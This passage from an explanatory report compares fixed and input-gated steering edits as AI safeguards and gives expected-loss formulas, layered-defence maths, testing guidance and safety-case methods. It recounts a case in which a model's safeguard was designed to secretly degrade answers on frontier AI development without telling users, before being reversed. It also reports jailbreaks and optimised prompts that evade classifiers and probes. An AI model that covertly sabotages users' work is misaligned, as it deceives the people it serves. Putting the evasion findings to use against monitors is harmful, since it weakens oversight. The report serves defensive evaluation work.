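A gate can make it easier to investigate a user's complaint about an answer. The operator can log the gate's score and threshold for every request, see that the treaty question scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.4, and rerun it with the edit switched off. DSAS gives more detail, with a score for each token. The operator can also switch off a fixed edit and rerun the request, but can't use the log to identify which answers are worth checking, because the edit was active for all of them.

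From a gate's log, an operator can learn only why the edit was on, not which features of the request produced the score or how the added vector led to the words of the answer. Cheng and colleagues describe the lack of an interpretable explanation for steering as a general problem, and their work on refusal partly addresses it. In two small models, they built refusal vectors in three ways and traced the connections through which each one acted. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and one set could largely replace another. Findings about one refusal vector may therefore apply to others, though they don't yet explain individual answers.

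A hand-off is easier to explain than trained rerouting because a different model wrote the answer. When Anthropic's API blocks a request to Fable, the response includes the refusal category, and some of the company's other interfaces record each fallback. A model with trained rerouting produces no such record unless the operator adds a detector.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Good logs help the operator, but users don't learn from them that an intervention happened. Anthropic deliberately hid from users Fable 5's first safeguard against frontier model development, but not its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

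Willison (2026) preserved the system card's original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic wrote that the new interventions would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on work such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and specialised chips. It said that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". The methods would include "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which trains a small number of weights.

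The researcher Nathan Lambert quoted Anthropic's reasons in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The company feared that Fable would help other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier would also affect people willing to break them.

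Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those few organisations could still be large. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the interventions, the safeguards would change at least 30% of their requests. Large developers probably send more than average, which would lower that share.

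Anthropic's testing showed that such edits can have unplanned effects. In section 7.6 of the card, which still discusses the original safeguards, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls "apparent distress" in Mythos 5. It monitored the model's text and activations for signs of distress and found no increase with the version it launched. Anthropic doesn't say in this section whether the reasoning failures also stopped. It also interviewed the model about the safeguards and reports that Mythos 5 raised concerns, that the central ones were resolved before launch, and that the model preferred the visible version that came later.

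Critics objected within hours of the release. Lambert wrote that a model which becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier with a visible downgrade. Goldman quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball, who argued that "secret sabotage" lent support to people who regard AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, an objection that also applies to a visible restriction.

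Because the safeguard was secret, nobody could tell a sabotaged answer from an ordinary mistake. Suppose the model gives poor answers to 5% of requests without the safeguard, and the safeguard spoils every answer it touches. Across all traffic, the safeguard would cause about 0.6% of poor answers, so most users who blamed it for a poor answer would be wrong. In an organisation where it affected 30% of requests, it would cause about 90% of the poor answers there. A researcher testing a new training method with Fable's code would not know whether a bad result came from the method or from the safeguard.

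*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for reversing the decision. Anthropic said that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could target requests more narrowly, so the company could release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and switched to a visible fallback. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

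Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to probe, since visible notices can save an attacker many attempts. But secrecy gives limited protection against skilled developers, who can run the code they receive and compare it with another model's. It also prevents outsiders from checking how often a safeguard misfires. The hidden safeguard would have affected an estimated 0.03% of requests, or about three in 10,000, with nothing to mark them. The revised account of the safeguards in section 1.5 of the card omits this estimate and gives no new one, so readers can't tell how many more requests the visible version affects.

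Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more broadly from this case that training a model toward a published specification of its intended behavior guarantees little if the company can alter the model while it is answering. AI companies should therefore, it argues, take guarantees about this stage as seriously as the specifications. Such a guarantee is simpler to give for a fixed edit, since one public statement covers every answer. If the edit is input-conditioned, users can learn from a general statement only that an intervention may occur, and they need a notice with each affected answer to know that it did.

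## What evidence should decide the choice

An operator choosing between a fixed edit and a gated one weighs a small loss on many harmless requests against a larger risk on a few harmful ones. An expected-loss calculation lets the operator compare the two and helps identify which measurements matter most.

### A rule for expected loss

Let $p$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $c$ the edit's average cost on a harmless request, and $H$ the harm done by one successful attack. Attacks succeed at rate $s_0$ without the edit and $s_1$ with it. The gate has a false-trigger rate of $f$ and a missed-trigger rate of $m$. If both designs use the same edit, the expected losses per request are

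$$L_{\text{fixed}} = (1-p)\,c + p\,s_1 H,$$
$$L_{\text{gated}} = (1-p)\,f c + p\,\big[m s_0 + (1-m)s_1\big]H.$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that gating wins when

$$(1-p)(1-f)\,c \;>\; p\,m\,(s_0 - s_1)\,H.$$

The left side is the loss the gate avoids on harmless requests, and the right side is the extra harm from missed triggers. Both $c$ and $H$ can be measured in spoiled answers to harmless requests.

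This example uses invented inputs of $p = 0.0001$, $f = 0.0005$, $c = 0.01$, $s_0 = 0.5$ and $s_1 = 0.1$. If the gate misses 10% of harmful requests ($m = 0.1$), gating is better as long as a successful attack is less than about 2,500 times as bad as a spoiled answer. If attackers adapt and raise $m$ to 0.9, that threshold falls to about 278 times.

Even then, having no edit is better than the fixed edit when $H$ is below about 250, because the fixed edit's damage to harmless answers outweighs the harm it prevents. The leaky gate does so little damage to them that it beats having no edit once $H$ exceeds 1.25.

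The false-trigger rate $f$ hardly affects this comparison. Raising it from 0.05% to 1% lowers the first limit only from about 2,500 to 2,475, whereas halving the missed-trigger rate $m$ doubles the limit. An operator who is unsure which design to use therefore learns more from a better estimate of $m$ than of $f$.

A fixed edit is equivalent to a gate that always opens, with $f = 1$ and $m = 0$. Before giving up on a gate, an operator can lower its threshold. Suppose a lower threshold gives $f = 0.01$ and $m = 0.02$. This gate is better than the original once $H$ exceeds about 30, and better than the fixed edit until $H$ reaches about 12,400. These figures assume a loss of only 0.01 per false trigger. If each false trigger meant a lost answer, the lower threshold would be much less attractive.

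### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the gated and fixed edits are equally strong, but a gate allows a stronger edit. If the gated edit stops every attack that triggers the gate but also spoils every harmless answer it touches, then with $m = 0.1$ it is better than the fixed edit for any value of $H$, because it lets through fewer attacks and does less damage to harmless requests. With $m = 0.9$, the same gated edit is better only when $H$ is below about 271, a slightly lower threshold than with the weaker edit.

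The rule also uses average success rates, although only the prompts that the gate misses affect the comparison. Those prompts may be so well disguised that the edit wouldn't have stopped them either. If the edited model would answer 40% of them and the original model 50%, the limit at $m = 0.9$ rises from 278 to about 1,110. Gating is less risky when the gate and the edit tend to fail on the same prompts, because the operator gives up little protection by leaving the edit off.

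Another omission is how people react to a safeguard. An attacker who needs many attempts may give up, which makes an imperfect safeguard more useful than one would expect from its success rate. A harmless user may also give up after one needless refusal and lose more than a single answer. If the most determined attackers would also do the most damage, their requests should get extra weight in $m$.

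### Layered designs

An operator doesn't have to choose only one design. A mild fixed edit can run on every request while a gate adds a stronger one. Let $c'$ be the cost of the mild edit and $s'$ the rate at which attacks succeed against it. If the total edit is the same once the gate opens, adding the mild edit beneath the gate is worthwhile when

$$p\,m\,(s_0 - s')\,H \;>\; (1-p)(1-f)\,c'.$$

If gains grow linearly with the dose and losses quadratically, as Wolf and colleagues derived for small doses, a quarter-strength edit has a quarter of the gain and a sixteenth of the loss. With the invented inputs, this mild edit is then worth adding once $H$ exceeds about 625 at $m = 0.1$, or 69 at $m = 0.9$. These thresholds are a quarter of those at which a full-strength fixed edit would beat the gate.

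Real edits may be less favourable. At low strength, the vector that Stickland and colleagues tested barely reduced jailbreaks of the original model but still made its answers worse. *Steering Externalities* reports that a mild edit made for some other purpose can make jailbreaks easier. The operator also has to recalibrate the gate if it reads activations that the mild edit has changed.

Adding more detectors is the commoner kind of layering. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends independent filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of a model's reasoning and internal signals. The benefit depends on how independent the layers really are. If attacks get past two layers at rates $a$ and $b$, and the correlation between the two failures is $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

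$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their failures are uncorrelated, but 5.5% if $\rho = 0.5$.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure this correlation for seven safeguards on the open model Vicuna 7B. They attacked each safeguard separately with an automated search that combines fluent sentences. Without a safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded. One safeguard, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, reduced this to 3%, but with any of the other six the rate stayed between 65% and 75%. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, used a thirtieth of the search budget and succeeded against the classifier 19% of the time.

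The correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs with the classifier, which blocked almost everything. Much of this agreement came from some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others, rather than from shared weaknesses, since two independent runs of the attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore can't attribute the shared failures to particular combinations of safeguards, though they also stress that the safeguards are not independent.

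Each safeguard faced different prompts, so these correlations measure whether the safeguards are vulnerable to the same harmful requests. The formula requires data on failures on identical prompts, and neither quantity determines what an attacker can achieve against the complete stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured the complete stack and found that estimates based on separate tests were too optimistic, implying a false-refusal rate of 60% when the real rate was 83%. An operator should therefore test the system as deployed.

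### Turning the quantities into tests

| Quantity | Test |
|---|---|
| False triggers, $f$ | Run the gate on real traffic without acting on it, and have people review what it flags |
| Cost on harmless requests, $c$ | Answer the same requests with the edit on and off, and compare the answers blind |
| Cost on benign neighbours | Repeat that comparison on harmless requests that resemble known failures |
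| Missed triggers, $m$ | Give attackers time to adapt to the running system |
| Attack success, $s_0$ and $s_1$ | Rerun every missed prompt with the edit forced off and forced on |
| Drift | Repeat all these tests after each change to the model or the gate |
| Behaviour near the threshold | Reword requests that score close to it, and count how often the outcome changes |

Measuring rare errors requires large samples. If a gate misfires on 5 in 10,000 harmless requests, there is a 61% chance that a test with 1,000 harmless prompts will show no misfires. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 200,000 requests. The sample also has to resemble real use. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, and found that the rate was different on other harmless text.

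The missed-trigger rate can't be measured from traffic in the same way. With the invented inputs and $m = 0.1$, a gate that processes a million requests flags about 90 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones, few enough for people to read. The 10 harmful requests it misses are among more than 999,000 others, so a random sample would almost never include them. Estimates of $m$ therefore have to come mainly from deliberate attacks.

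Those attacks need to target the gate in use. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time, and it blocked 89% of plain harmful requests, but it blocked none of the 100 prompts their search had optimised against it. Large commercial systems are also vulnerable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, evades deployed classifiers almost perfectly. Even 0.9 would be too low a value for $m$ against an attacker who uses it.

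Reporting attack success at several levels of attacker effort is more informative than reporting a single figure. Russinovich did this for several defences against injected instructions. Averaged over 36 test conditions, the success rate against the steering defence, a fixed edit, rose from 14.7% with the attacker's starting prompts to 17.5% after optimisation. It rose by about 7 points against each of the two strongest rival defences. Attackers therefore gained less by adapting to the fixed edit, and most of the attacks that succeeded against it needed no optimisation. Tran and colleagues report success against fixed and adaptive attacks alongside over-refusal and general ability for four families of models, so readers can see the trade-offs.

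Attackers may also choose poor tactics, which makes the estimate of $m$ too low. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a case study of how the choice of attack policy can make monitor evaluations misleading.

The harm $H$ depends on how useful a jailbroken answer is. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models and found that more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Claude Opus 4 lost a large part of its accuracy on science questions under earlier attacks, which might suggest counting a successful jailbreak as less than full access to a model's capabilities. But Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss of capability when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

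Benign neighbours should come from the model under test. Canesse and colleagues' *PatchBench* lists the 50 clearest failures for each of eight models. Of the 309 distinct prompts on these lists, 241 appear on only one. A model may also fail on prompts from another model's list, since each list is limited to 50, but a new model still needs its own list. The scoring should be checked too. The automatic judge's labels matched those of human reviewers on 92.6% of a sample, but it missed more refusals than it falsely flagged, so the neighbour scores may be slightly too high.

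Updating the model can change how a gate that reads activations behaves, even if the gate's settings stay the same. The same kind of probe that blocked none of the optimised prompts on Vicuna blocked 49% on Llama 2 7B, while the safeguards that read only text had identical block rates on both models. An operator should first run the unchanged system twice to tell drift from ordinary variation. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts, 6.3% of the responses differed, although the model was set to always output the most likely token. In 4.7% of the repeated pairs, their automatic judge also changed its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded.

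Requests that score just above the gate's threshold resemble those just below it, but only those above it get the edit. A sudden difference in user ratings at the threshold is therefore a good estimate of the edit's effect on borderline requests in real use.

### Official guidance and safety cases

Governments have published advice on testing safeguards against misuse, but it doesn't recommend either fixed or conditioned edits. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers are being considered, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute advises developers to involve third parties in gathering or assessing the evidence.

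Most of the tests above would fit the third and fourth steps. But the five steps concern misuse, so an operator who followed them alone could approve a fixed edit that stops attacks but ruins ordinary answers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* would help fill this gap because it recommends that companies publish their safeguards' false-positive rates on benign prompts and how easily the safeguards can be bypassed. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way they offer a model, since safeguards can differ between users and platforms, as they do for Fable and Mythos.

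A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on a model's lack of dangerous abilities from cases based on measures that control those abilities. An edited model needs the second kind, while a hand-off needs both, because it relies on the classifier as a control measure and on the fallback model being unable to do serious harm.

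*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they need for each additional answer. Account bans would interrupt this test, so the testers keep their accounts and receive a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

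The developer then estimates the annual risk as

$$R = ND\int_0^\infty q(t)\,w(t)\,dt.$$

$N$ is the number of attempts to cause harm each year, $D$ the damage from a success, $q(t)$ the chance of success after spending time $t$, and $w(t)$ the distribution of time that people are willing to spend. Safeguards delay progress. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day and needs $E(r)$ days to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests, then

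$$q_{\text{safeguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = q_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

Suppose a project needs 100 requests at 10 a day, and evading the safeguards takes another 30 days. The attacker then has the same chance of success by day 40 as they would have had by day 10 with an unprotected model. If the time before attackers give up is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 days, 61% are still trying on day 10 and 14% on day 40. Unlike the expected-loss rule, this calculation accounts for attackers who give up.

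The developer must also keep the risk below a set threshold instead of minimising the combined loss, which can change the choice of design. With the original invented inputs, 10% of attacks succeed against the fixed edit. Against the gated edit, 14% succeed when $m$ is 0.1 and 46% when $m$ is 0.9. If the threshold corresponds to a 20% success rate, the developer can choose the gate for its lower loss when $m$ is 0.1, but has to reject it when $m$ is 0.9, however much it spares harmless users.

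A shared universal jailbreak would remove most of the delay for everyone. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and correct a dangerous deployment within one month. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after safeguards failed completely. They acknowledge this approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests, and call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

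Measures of attackers' effort are becoming more common. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, although they could still bypass every system in some way. *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the average cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, and gives a lower bound for models on which the search found none.

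None of this guidance is binding. The AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it doesn't seek to mandate requirements but hopes to establish practices that could inform formal standards. Draft guidelines on misuse from the US standards agency NIST are also voluntary.

### The missing experiment

The most useful evidence would come from testing the same edit on one model in fixed, gated and graded forms. Attackers would get the same time, information and feedback against each version, and the harmless test requests would come from real traffic. No published study appears to combine all these features, but several have some of them.

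| Study | Designs compared | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canesse and colleagues | Fixed and gated with the same vector, plus two graded methods | Fixed set of prompts | Generated neighbours and MMLU |
| Sheng and colleagues | Fixed, gated and graded | Stored jailbreaks, with GCG rerun on the fixed and graded versions | Benchmarks |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Fixed and gated with the same direction | Three kinds of jailbreak | Benchmarks |
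| Russinovich | A fixed edit and rival defences | The same adaptive search for each | Agent tasks |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Classifiers without activation edits | Paid testers | Production traffic |

*PatchBench* is the closest match in its choice of designs, and Russinovich's study in its treatment of attackers. Neither includes real traffic, which usually only the company running a service can see.

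The experiment should test each design at several strengths, which *PatchBench* did not do. Attackers should know how the defence works and see what a real user would see, including any notice that a gate has fired. For prompts that get past the gate, the researchers should record what the fixed and graded versions would have done.

Detecting a smaller difference between designs takes more attacks. Distinguishing a 14% success rate from a 10% one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,000 independent harmful requests per design, while distinguishing 46% from 10% takes about 20. A small experiment could therefore show whether adaptive attackers can make a gate fail badly, even if it couldn't rank designs that perform almost equally well. However, repeated uses of the same jailbreak are not independent, so 20 successes with one jailbreak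 would be weaker evidence than 20 successes with separately discovered ones.
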